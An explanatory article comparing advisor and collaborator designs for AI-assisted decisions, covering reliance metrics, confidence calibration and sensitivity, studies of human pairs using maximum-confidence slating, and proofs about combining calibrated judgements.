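# How people use AI advice after a first judgement: advisor and collaborator designs compared

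## The two-step decision and the two designs

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person and a computer model judge the same case before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier both examine a scan for signs of cancer, or a loan officer and a credit model both assess an applicant. The person and the model often make mistakes on different cases, so together they could be right more often than either alone. Whether they are depends largely on what happens when they disagree. Usually the person makes the final decision, and the result then depends heavily on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Alternatively, a rule set in advance determines which of the two answers to use. Researchers have run experiments on both arrangements, but they use the same terms for different things.

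### One case, step by step

In a typical experiment, the person first sees a case and gives an initial judgement, usually with a confidence rating. They then see the AI's answer, often with a confidence rating too, and make a final decision, which is the only one that counts.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people follow this sequence to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants classified a review, rated their confidence, saw the AI's classification and could then change their answer. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, had people drive two simulated robots and pick the one that responded with less delay. Both the person's answer and the AI's came with a confidence rating from 1 to 4.

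The two-step sequence comes from older research on what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, in which the judge is responsible for the decision and the advisor supplies an opinion. Its main advantage is that researchers can record the person's initial judgement. If a doctor ends up with the same diagnosis as the AI, a researcher without that record cannot know whether the AI changed anything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used a procedure of two or more steps. Four studies, some of which also ran the two-step version, used the concurrent order, in which the AI's output appears together with the case.

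Many papers call the two-step procedure "sequential", referring to the steps within one case. They don't mean a long chain of actions in which each choice changes the next situation, as when a robot searches a building room by room. Each new case starts afresh, except for whatever the person has learned about the AI.

### Who settles a disagreement

In an advisor design, the AI gives a recommendation and the person makes the final decision. In a collaborator design, the person gives an answer and a confidence level, the AI gives its own judgement, and a fixed rule that the person cannot overrule settles any disagreement.

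The most important rule in what follows is Maximum Confidence Slating (MCS), which psychologists first tried on pairs of people. It takes the more confident judgement in each case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, express the same idea in probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, their version follows whoever's probability is furthest from one half. If one judge puts the probability of cancer at 0.1 and the other at 0.8, the distances are 0.4 and 0.3, so the rule chooses "no cancer". With only two judges, averaging the probabilities and rounding gives the same answer, because the average falls on the same side of one half as the probability further from it.

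MCS doesn't specify how to resolve ties, which will be common with a four-point scale, so a designer has to add a tie-break such as a coin flip. Other rules involve more people, such as a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person decides when the first person and the AI disagree.

The definitions depend on who settles the disagreement, not on what the AI is called. Many researchers and companies call an AI a "collaborator", "teammate" or "peer" even though the person makes every decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of disease screening by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), describes AI-assisted decision-making as a collaborative process, but it used an advisor design because its participants received advice and then chose for themselves. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) also used an advisor design, in which the AI gave advice as a recommender, analyser or devil's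 advocate.

Labels can still change behaviour. In a study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University and reported in the magazine Success, managers checked the same work less thoroughly if they thought an AI "employee" had produced it than if they thought an AI tool had. Labels can also make it less clear who is responsible. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of how designers and developers work with language models, a user-experience researcher remarked that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Both findings are about how people treat an AI whose output they are still free to reject. An experiment that tells participants "the AI is your partner" and then lets them decide tests the effect of that instruction and provides little evidence about MCS.

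### The same scan under both designs

Suppose a doctor looks at a scan and judges it benign, with a confidence of 2 out of 4. The AI classifies it as malignant, with a confidence of 3 out of 4.

In an advisor design, the doctor sees the AI's answer and chooses whether to switch to it or stay with her initial judgement of benign. If the growth is malignant, switching is correct reliance on the AI, and staying is under-reliance, because she keeps a wrong judgement against correct advice. If the growth is benign, switching is over-reliance, because she gives up a correct judgement for wrong advice, and staying is correct self-reliance.

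In a collaborator design with MCS, the final decision is malignant because the AI's confidence rating of 3 is higher than the doctor's 2, whatever she thinks of the AI. This corrects her mistake if the growth is malignant, but overrides her correct judgement if it is benign. In the benign case, the patient gets the same wrong diagnosis as under over-reliance, but "over-reliance" would be the wrong name for the error because the doctor never gave up her answer. Reducing over-reliance calls for helping people to spot bad advice, while reducing the error under MCS calls for confidence ratings that better reflect whether an answer is correct.

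That separation holds only if the rule uses the initial judgements. In the procedure of Nguyen and colleagues, people saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own before MCS selected the final answer. The doctor's reaction to the AI therefore matters again. She might switch to malignant, which leaves the rule nothing to settle, and if the growth was benign, she has over-relied on the AI. She might instead keep her answer and raise her confidence to 4, in which case the rule selects benign. A change in confidence alone can also change the result. If a doctor starts with benign at 4 and keeps that answer but drops to 2 out of respect for the AI, the rule selects the AI's answer because its confidence is 3. So a rule removes the person's reliance on the AI from the final choice, but people can still rely on the AI in any revision they make beforehand.

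### Eight patterns, four of them informative

When a question has two possible answers, the initial judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Schemmer and colleagues name four of them. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) name all eight, according to whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

| Initial judgement | AI | Final decision | Schemmer's term | Campagner's term |
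|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | none | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | none | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
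| Right | Right | Wrong | none | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | none | Beneficial reliance |

Papers define "over-reliance" differently. In the last column, it covers any switch to the AI's answer, so it can be beneficial. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in about ten of their 22 studies, counts every case in which the AI and the final decision are both wrong, even if the person would have been wrong alone. Over-reliance rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable. From here on, the term means only abandoning a correct initial judgement because of wrong advice.

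Reliance, unlike trust, is what a person does with the advice, regardless of how they feel about it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the four patterns in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If a doctor's first judgement, the AI's advice and the doctor's final decision are all "benign", we cannot tell from the record whether the doctor relied on the AI or ignored it.

The radiology experiment in Campagner's paper shows that agreement with an AI can be a misleading measure of reliance on it. Twelve radiologists, who were right 79% of the time alone, judged 120 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Their final decisions matched the AI's answer in 71% of cases, but they changed their minds to match it in only 3% of cases. Two judges who are each right about four times in five on a yes-or-no question will agree on roughly two-thirds of cases even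 if they judge independently.

When a person and the AI agree, the experimenter can still detect some influence by recording the person's confidence at both steps. Campagner and colleagues count it as a sign of good influence when people who share a right answer with the AI become more confident, or when people who share a wrong one become less confident. This is reasonable, though it measures only a change in confidence, since the decision stays the same.

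With three or more possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. This could happen in the screening task of von Felten and colleagues, where the options were a cold, influenza and dengue fever. If the person then switches to the AI's answer, the switch is visible but replaces one error with another.

Schemmer and colleagues summarise reliance across many cases with two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Under-reliance is 1 minus RAIR, and over-reliance is 1 minus RSR.

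RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Among participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, which means they switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. Someone who switched at random in three out of ten disagreements would have scored about the same. The paper interprets the results as showing that people were good at resisting wrong advice, but these participants were reluctant to switch at all, and there is little sign that they could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

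### What a confidence rating is worth

In an advisor design, confidence is one of the few clues a person has about a particular answer, since an AI's overall accuracy does not show which of its answers are wrong. Under MCS, confidence determines the outcome of every disagreement. Two properties of confidence matter and are easy to confuse.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If an AI gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC2, which Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (Machine-learning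 papers report a similar-looking AUC, but that one measures how well a model separates two classes of case, such as benign and malignant.)

A small example shows the two coming apart. Systems A and B each judge 100 scans, and each gets 70 right.

- System A attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer. Its calibration is perfect. Its AUROC2 is 0.5, because its confidence never varies and so gives no hint of which answers are wrong.
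- System B attaches 95% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Its calibration is poor: it states 90% on average and is right 70% of the time. But its AUROC2 is about 0.74, because the answers with the higher confidence really are better.

Suppose each system is paired, under MCS, with a person who states 75% on every scan and is right 75% of the time, whether B states 95% or 85%. With System A, the pair always uses the person's answer and is right 75% of the time. With System B, the pair always uses the system's answer because B overstates its confidence. The pair is then right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the person alone.

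B's problem is easy to fix by relabelling its 95% confidence as 90% and its 85% as 50%, the shares of those answers that were actually right. The ranking of its answers, and hence its AUROC2, stays the same. The pair now uses B's answers on the 50 scans where B is right 90% of the time and the person's answers on the other 50, and its accuracy reaches 82.5%. Relabelling could not do this for System A, because A's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers note more generally that designers can often repair calibration after training, while improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

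The example generously assumes that the person does as well on the scans that are hard for B as on the rest. Scans that are hard for an AI may well be hard for people too. Peng and colleagues warn that a judge whose confidence is accurate over all cases may be badly miscalibrated on the subset where a rule defers to that judge.

Nguyen and colleagues call their AI "well-calibrated" or "poorly-calibrated" based on AUROC2, so in the terms above, they varied its sensitivity. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses separate measures for calibration and sensitivity, and treats AUROC2 as independent of how high the confidence ratings are overall.

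### Better than the person, or better than both

Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that joint decisions are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues express this by comparing joint accuracy with the higher of the two individual accuracies. In the example above, the repaired System B achieves complementarity because the pair is 82.5% accurate, compared with 75% for the person and 70% for the AI. Nguyen and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only that the pair be at least as accurate as either member, which a pair could meet by always copying its more accurate member.

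Many studies report the weaker result that people with AI beat people without it. This is easy to achieve when the AI is the better judge. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 75%. The AI has helped the person, but the person's involvement has lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with using the AI's answers unchanged. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports this pattern among 95 people who judged how well tutors had praised their students, with help from GPT-4 models. People with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, and experienced tutors in particular often overrode correct suggestions.

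The accuracy that people with AI advice must beat also depends on which cases are chosen. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was right 86% of the time on the usual data, but the experimenters picked reviews so that half of its answers would be wrong. This made participants more accurate than the AI, so they had to beat their own accuracy before advice. Without explanations, they did not, as they were right 55.5% of the time before advice and 53.9% after it. If the AI had kept its usual accuracy, the same people would have needed to beat 86%.

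## Experiments with pairs of people

Researchers studied both designs with pairs of people before putting an AI in the second role. Experiments on advice followed the judge-advisor procedure, with a second person as the advisor. In experiments on joint decisions, two people answered separately and then either talked until they agreed or left the choice to a rule. The joint-decision experiments provide the clearest results on when MCS fails.

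### How much weight people give to advice

Experiments on advice often use questions with numerical answers, because an estimate can move part of the way towards the advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, next to their own estimate and another student's, which a computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50. They could revise freely, and they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. They did not learn the correct dates during the experiment.

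Yaniv measured the influence of the advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. For example, one question was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, sees the advice 1830 and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years between the first answer and the advice, so the weight of advice is 20/75, or about 0.27. The average weight in the experiment was also about 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

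A weight of 0.5 is a sensible benchmark here because the advice came from other students, who on average knew about as much as the person reading it. Averaging two such estimates cancels part of the random error in each. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint between 1905 and 1830, which is 1867.5, would have been less than two years out instead of 16. The midpoint is rarely this close, but advice did make people in Yaniv's experiments more accurate, by less than it could have.

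Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people favour their own opinions. Their participants responded to the quality of advice but discounted both good and poor advice. They quickly formed opinions of advisors, who lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls the underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

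However, the average can mislead, because people combine their own estimate with the advice only some of the time. *Seeking advice* also notes this, citing work by Soll and Larrick among others. Someone who ignores three pieces of advice and adopts a fourth outright has an average weight of 0.25, the same as someone who always moves a quarter of the way towards the advice. On a yes-or-no question, people can only keep their own answer or adopt the advised one. The people in the hotel-review experiment were similarly reluctant to switch.

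Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not the reasons behind someone else's. If people weigh an opinion by how much evidence for it comes to mind, they will tend to favor their own. People who know more about a subject should then discount advice more, since they can think of more support for their own view, and Yaniv found that they did. People also gave less weight to advice that was far from their initial estimate. For example, someone who thinks a town is 10 miles away might accept "15" as a correction but dismiss "80" as a mistake, even though their own estimate may be wrong.

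Whether underweighting is an error depends on the situation. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would earn more if they gave advice more weight, as Soll and Larrick showed. But it argues that people bring habits from a world in which trusting others too readily can do them serious harm. *Context of advice* adds that 0.5 is the wrong benchmark when the advisor is an expert, because the expert's estimate deserves more than half the weight. This matters for AI advice because the AI is often more accurate than the person it advises.

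### Two people who share their confidence

Two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question can't settle on a midpoint, so they need some way to tell which of them is more likely to be right. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested whether sharing confidence helps them do this. Two people watched two displays, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and they had to say which display it was. Each person answered privately and then saw the other's answer. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

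The researchers estimated the visual sensitivity of each person and of the pair's joint decisions, meaning how quickly answers became reliable as the contrast difference grew. They then compared the results with four models of how the two people might reach a joint decision. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities. The last two columns give each model's prediction for two equally sensitive people and for a pair in which one person is a quarter as sensitive as the other.

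| What the pair uses | Predicted sensitivity of the pair | Members at 1 and 1 | Members at 1 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, with a coin flip for disagreements | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Answers only, following whoever has proved more accurate | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| What each person saw and how reliable their vision is, as separate facts | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.03 |

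In the confidence model, a person's confidence is the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their vision. The pair adds up the two confidences, counting one answer as positive and the other as negative, and chooses the answer that matches the sign of the total. When two people disagree, this is always the more confident person's answer, so the model is equivalent to MCS.

Four experiments distinguished between the models. In the first, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity did better than their better member alone, which is impossible under either answers-only model. On each trial of the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display, to both or to neither. The 11 pairs still outperformed their better member when the noise was equal. When it was unequal, they made no reliable gain on average, and most pairs did worse than the stronger member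 alone if the weaker member had less than about 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity.

The third experiment was close to an advisor design without confidence ratings. Its 14 pairs could share only their answers, and a computer settled each disagreement by picking one member at random. These pairs did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In the fourth experiment, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they still did better than their better member. So to beat the better member on this task, people needed to hear how sure their partner was on each trial, but didn't need a record of who had been right.

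The cut-off at 0.4 follows from the confidence model. The pair beats its better member only if (s₁ + s₂) / √2 is larger than s₁, which means s₂ must be more than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times s₁. For example, a sharp-sighted person might judge a contrast difference correctly 84% of the time, while a partner with four times as much visual noise judges it correctly 60% of the time. If their noise is independent and they always choose the more confident answer, the pair is right about 81% of the time. Two sharp-sighted people would reach 92%.

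The loss occurs in this model even though nobody exaggerates their confidence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) explains it with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. An umpire may feel sure because the foot seemed to be well over the line or because he has a clear view. His colleague hears only that he is sure, not why. If the umpires could tell each other both where the foot seemed to land and how clear their view was, they could give the clearer view more weight and would never do worse than the better umpire. In the numerical example, that would bring the pair to about 85%.

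### Taking the more confident answer without discussion

The pairs who benefited in these experiments had talked to each other. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) showed that people who never met could produce the same kind of gain. Working alone, 38 students did 256 trials of the same visual task and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat matched them by accuracy into 19 virtual pairs and rescaled their ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, because otherwise a habitually confident person could win most disagreements. Koriat then applied maximum-confidence slating (MCS), which takes the more confident member's answer, to every trial.

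MCS was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair and 67.0% for the other. It beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person and taking the most confident of the three answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. The pattern was the same with the ratings before rescaling.

The gain is consistent but small, probably because confidence was a weak clue to which member was right. Koriat's figures imply that the two members disagreed on about 39% of trials and that the more confident one was right on only about 56% of those, so MCS raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

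Koriat found the same pattern when 60 students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. The table shows these results and those of three further tests, which were designed to include many items that most people get wrong.

| Task | Better member | MCS | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual target | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Area of countries | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
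| Population of countries | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

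On the items that most people get wrong, MCS did worse than either member, and the best policy was to take the less confident answer. The drop was clear for the lines and shapes combined, but for general knowledge it was small enough to be chance. Nobody can use that policy in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which questions mislead people.

### Why confidence follows the majority

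In Koriat's examples, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the more confident one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong. In both cases, the more confident person tends to choose the answer most people would give, although neither person knows what others have answered.

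The proposed explanation is that people answer by recalling a few clues, and that those with similar experience draw on much the same stock of clues. They choose the answer that most of their clues support, and are more confident when more of the clues agree. For example, if 70% of the clues about Australia's capital suggest Sydney (it is the largest city, it held the Olympics) and each person recalls five at random, about 84% of people will choose Sydney, with an average of 3.8 clues supporting it. The other 16% will correctly choose Canberra, with an average of only 3.2 clues supporting it. They will be less confident because people who reach the unpopular answer usually do so by a narrow margin.

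On this account, confidence tracks accuracy only when the clues people share point to the right answer. They usually do for questions not chosen for their difficulty, such as those about the randomly paired countries. MCS can therefore perform well overall in a test on ordinary questions while lowering accuracy on the minority of questions that are misleading.

The benefit also depends on how independent the two answers are, since two people who always agree leave MCS nothing to choose between. In Koriat's visual and geographical tasks, the gain was larger for pairs whose answers overlapped less. Koriat also applied the rule to a single person who judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart. This added little because people mostly repeat their own answers. On the items that most people get right, the more confident answers beat the less confident ones by only 2.7 percentage points,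 compared with 6.6 for two different people.

### Whether MCS can replace discussion

Koriat had paired people of similar accuracy, but real partners are seldom matched this way. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, did not match them. 29 pairs of men who knew each other did the visual task and rated their confidence on a five-step scale. When they disagreed, a computer picked one of them at random to make the joint decision. In 14 pairs that person saw only the partner's answer and confidence, while in 15 pairs the two could also talk. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. They then worked out what MCS would have chosen from the same initial judgements.

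The 14 silent pairs were in effect using an advisor design with confidence ratings, so the study compares the two designs on the same answers. MCS beat the better member only when the weaker member's sensitivity was more than about 0.6 times the stronger member's. MCS did as well as the pairs themselves when this ratio was above 0.8, and worse when it was below.

People had an advantage over MCS because they could judge how reliable a partner's confidence was, whereas MCS treats a confidence rating of 4 the same way whoever gives it. Pairs tended to follow the member with the higher metacognitive sensitivity, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in whose answer they chose. However, these pairs made 256 judgements together and were told the right answer after each one, so they had an unusually good chance to learn whose confidence to trust.

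In the same study, rescaling confidence so that both members had the same average improved MCS slightly for well-matched pairs but made it slightly worse for unequal ones. When one person is more accurate, their higher average confidence is useful information, and rescaling removes it.

Discussion has its own weakness, which Bang's study could not show because it did not separate misleading items from the rest. Koriat (2015) made this distinction in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*. In one experiment, 40 pairs of students answered true-or-false geography questions alone, then discussed each one and gave a joint answer. Some questions exploited a common mistake. For example, most people think Lima is west of Miami because they picture South America directly below North America.

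Accuracy rose from 79% alone to 89% after discussion on questions that most people got right, but fell from 34% to 21% on the misleading ones. When the students later answered alone again, their accuracy on the misleading questions was 26%, still lower than at the start. When the joint answer to a misleading question was wrong, average confidence rose from 80% before the discussion to 84% after it. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 40 other pairs compared the lengths of lines.

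The more confident member's answer prevailed in only 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography, so the pairs didn't simply defer to confidence. Yet discussion helped more than MCS on the easy items and did more harm on the misleading ones. This fits the idea of a common stock of clues. Two people who talk bring more clues, and if most of the stock is misleading, the extra clues make the wrong answer look stronger. Puzzles with a provable solution may be an exception. Koriat cites work by Trouche and colleagues in which groups tended to adopt the right answer even when the person who had it was less confident, because that person could persuade the others with a good argument.

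Koriat also applied MCS to the initial judgements of these real pairs. Even on the easy items, MCS no longer beat the better member, who was right 86.5% of the time. The partners in these pairs differed in both accuracy and habitual confidence, unlike those in the virtual pairs of 2012.

### Partners who match each other's confidence

In the experiments so far, people had no reason to adjust their confidence ratings for MCS. In *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Bang (2015) studied what happens when people know that the more confident answer will count. In the main experiment, 30 pairs did the visual task alone and together. When they worked together, a computer chose the answer with the higher rating on a six-step scale, and the partners could influence the joint decision only through their ratings.

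Partners' average confidence was closer when they worked together than when they worked alone, and a high rating from one partner tended to raise the other's on the next trial. Bang calls this confidence matching. It persisted over 384 trials and also appeared with a continuous scale. The difference in the partners' accuracy was slightly larger when they worked together, so a convergence in accuracy doesn't explain the matching.

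Matching confidence is a reasonable strategy for partners of similar ability, because the same rating then means roughly the same chance of being right. It makes unequal pairs less accurate than they could be, because the more accurate partner should be more confident on average, and the difference in confidence should grow with the difference in ability. In Bang's pairs, the better partner was only slightly more confident, and the margin didn't grow reliably with the difference in ability. As a result, unequal pairs fell further short of the accuracy they could have reached. Bang's simulations suggest that matching does help unequal pairs when the less accurate partner starts out more confident.

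Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tested whether people change how confident they feel or only how confident they say they are. Participants worked with one underconfident and one overconfident partner, both computer-generated, but believed these were earlier participants. On some trials, they could ask for a second look at the display before deciding, which people tend to do when they feel unsure. When MCS settled disagreements and participants learned the right answers, their confidence ratings moved towards their partner's, but their requests for a second look did not change. When there was no rule for settling disagreements and no feedback, both changed.

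So MCS can alter the ratings it depends on. If one partner nearly always says "certain", the other's honest "fairly sure" almost never counts, so it makes sense for the other to raise their ratings. Those ratings then partly express how much influence the person wants. Matching confidence ratings seems to matter less when people can talk. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, studied 105 pairs answering general-knowledge questions. Partners' ratings converged whether they talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings, but convergence predicted better accuracy only when they could not talk.

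### With an AI as the partner

Some of these results should apply to an AI partner with little change. Yaniv's explanation for why people underweight advice applies to any advisor whose reasons they can't see. The arithmetic for pairs with unequal accuracy is also the same whether the second judge is a person or an AI, so if an AI is much more accurate than its user, MCS can do worse than the AI alone, even when both report their confidence honestly.

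Differences in how the confidence scale is used are a bigger problem between a person and an AI than between two people. Two students who both say "80%" may mean slightly different things, but a model's 80% can come from a calculation unrelated to how people use the number. Koriat's remedy of giving both judges the same average confidence would work poorly when their accuracy differs. Relabelling each judge's ratings, as was done for System B, is better, but it works only while people keep using the scale in the same way. If their confidence moves towards the AI's, a possibility later experiments test, the labels go out of date, and an AI with fixed ratings won't adjust in return.

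Koriat's reversal might not carry over to a person paired with an AI, because it depends on both judges using the same misleading clues, and an AI may use others. Software that looks up coordinates will put Lima east of Miami with full confidence, and MCS would then correct a mistake that two people would have reinforced. The same software may also be confidently wrong on cases that people find easy, a risk that Koriat's pairs did not face. How far an AI shares people's errors depends partly on how its developers trained it. For example, an image classifier trained on radiologists' labels can pick up the mistakes that radiologists share.

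## What can be proved about combining two judgements

How much a person and an AI can gain from each other depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Recent proofs quantify this dependence and show that confidence ratings, even perfectly calibrated ones, do not reveal how far the mistakes overlap.

### Three results from the same confidence ratings

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the person's probability that the answer is "yes" and q the AI's, and assume that both are calibrated. MCS follows whichever probability is further from 0.5:

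- if |p − 0.5| > |q − 0.5|, the final decision is the person's answer
- if |q − 0.5| > |p − 0.5|, the final decision is the AI's answer

This is the same as deciding "yes" whenever p + q is greater than 1.

Suppose a doctor is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time. The AI is 80% confident on half the scans and 60% confident on the rest, and it is right at those rates, so it is also right 70% of the time overall. MCS uses the AI's answers on the half where the AI is confident and the doctor's answers on the half where it is unsure. Its accuracy therefore depends on how many of the doctor's mistakes fall in the half where the AI is unsure.

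| Doctor's accuracy where the AI is confident | Doctor's accuracy where the AI is unsure | Accuracy of MCS | Accuracy if the better judge decided each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The doctor and the AI are calibrated and have the same confidence ratings in every row. Yet MCS beats both by 20 percentage points in one row and does worse than both by 10 points in another.

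Li and Steyvers calculate how much a person could gain from an AI's confidence ratings. They implicitly assume that the person is equally accurate whatever the AI's confidence, as in the top row. In their model, the person switches to the AI's answer once the AI's chance of being right reaches their own, which amounts to MCS with calibrated ratings. Under this assumption, a less accurate AI can be the better partner. By their formula, a person who is right 70% of the time would reach about 79% with an AI that is right 65% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.85, but about 76% with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.6. The less accurate AI's advantage shrinks if the person does worse on cases where the AI's confidence is low, because those are the cases left to the person.

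### Why calibration is not enough

The bottom row of the table is an example of a general problem. Peng and colleagues consider two or more calibrated judges answering yes-or-no questions, and a rule that combines their answers using only their probabilities, with no randomness. The goal is to get as many answers right as possible, and the judges' mistakes may be related in any way. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, but they prove that a rule can meet it only by essentially always deferring to the same judge.

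The proof constructs a set of cases that defeats any other rule. For MCS, 38 scans are enough to show the idea:

| Number of scans | Truth | Doctor's probability of "malignant" | AI's probability of "malignant" | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Malignant | 70% | 20% | Benign (wrong) |
| 3 | Benign | 70% | 0% | Benign (right) |
| 28 | Benign | 0% | 20% | Benign (right) |

Both judges are calibrated, because seven of the ten scans to which the doctor gives a 70% chance of malignancy are malignant, as are seven of the 35 to which the AI gives 20%. On the seven malignant scans, MCS follows the AI's wrong answer because 20% is further from 50% than 70% is. MCS and the AI therefore each get 31 of the 38 scans right, while the doctor gets 35. If we add 38 more scans with the roles of doctor and AI swapped, the doctor and the AI each get 66 of the 76 right, or 87%, and MCS gets 62, or 82%. For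 any rule that sometimes overrules the doctor and sometimes the AI, we can build a similar example in which the rule does worse than both, by choosing cases in which the overruled judge was right.

The example also shows a limit of calibration. The AI's 20% estimate is accurate across the 35 scans as a group, but every one of them that the doctor considers suspicious is malignant.

Full certainty is the one exception. A calibrated judge is always right when giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1. So one judge can safely make all the decisions except those where the other is certain. This is of little use in practice, because 95% confidence isn't enough and few real judges are right every time they claim to be certain.

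The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that MCS usually fails. The theorem also assumes that performance is measured by counting right answers. If the goal is to minimise the squared error of a probability, averaging the two probabilities never gives a larger error than the worse judge's. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with three or more possible answers.

They identify two ways around the problem, the first of which is independence. If the two judges' errors are unrelated once we know the truth, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, MCS is the best possible rule. Bayes' rule then multiplies the two judges' odds, and the product always favours the more confident judge's answer. But we can't count on independence when a doctor and an AI examine the same scan.

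The other is to use records of both judges' answers to the same cases, along with the correct answers, to learn how their errors overlap. A designer with such records would see that the doctor in the bottom row of the first table does better exactly where the AI is confident. Letting the better judge decide each half of the cases would then raise accuracy from 60% to 80%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for systems that assign each case to either the person or the AI. Such a system must identify where the person is better, and it can't fully do so if the person's advantage comes from information the system doesn't have, such as a conversation with the patient.

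### Combining answers with Bayes' rule

Instead of choosing between two judges, a system can calculate the probability of each answer given what both of them said. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and others that needs only the person's answer and track record, with no confidence rating:

probability of an answer ∝ (how often the person says what they said when that answer is true) × (the AI's probability for that answer)

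Suppose a doctor calls 80% of malignant scans malignant, but also 20% of benign ones. For one scan, the doctor says "malignant" and the AI puts the probability of malignancy at 30%. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for malignant and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for benign, so the combined probability of malignancy is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%.

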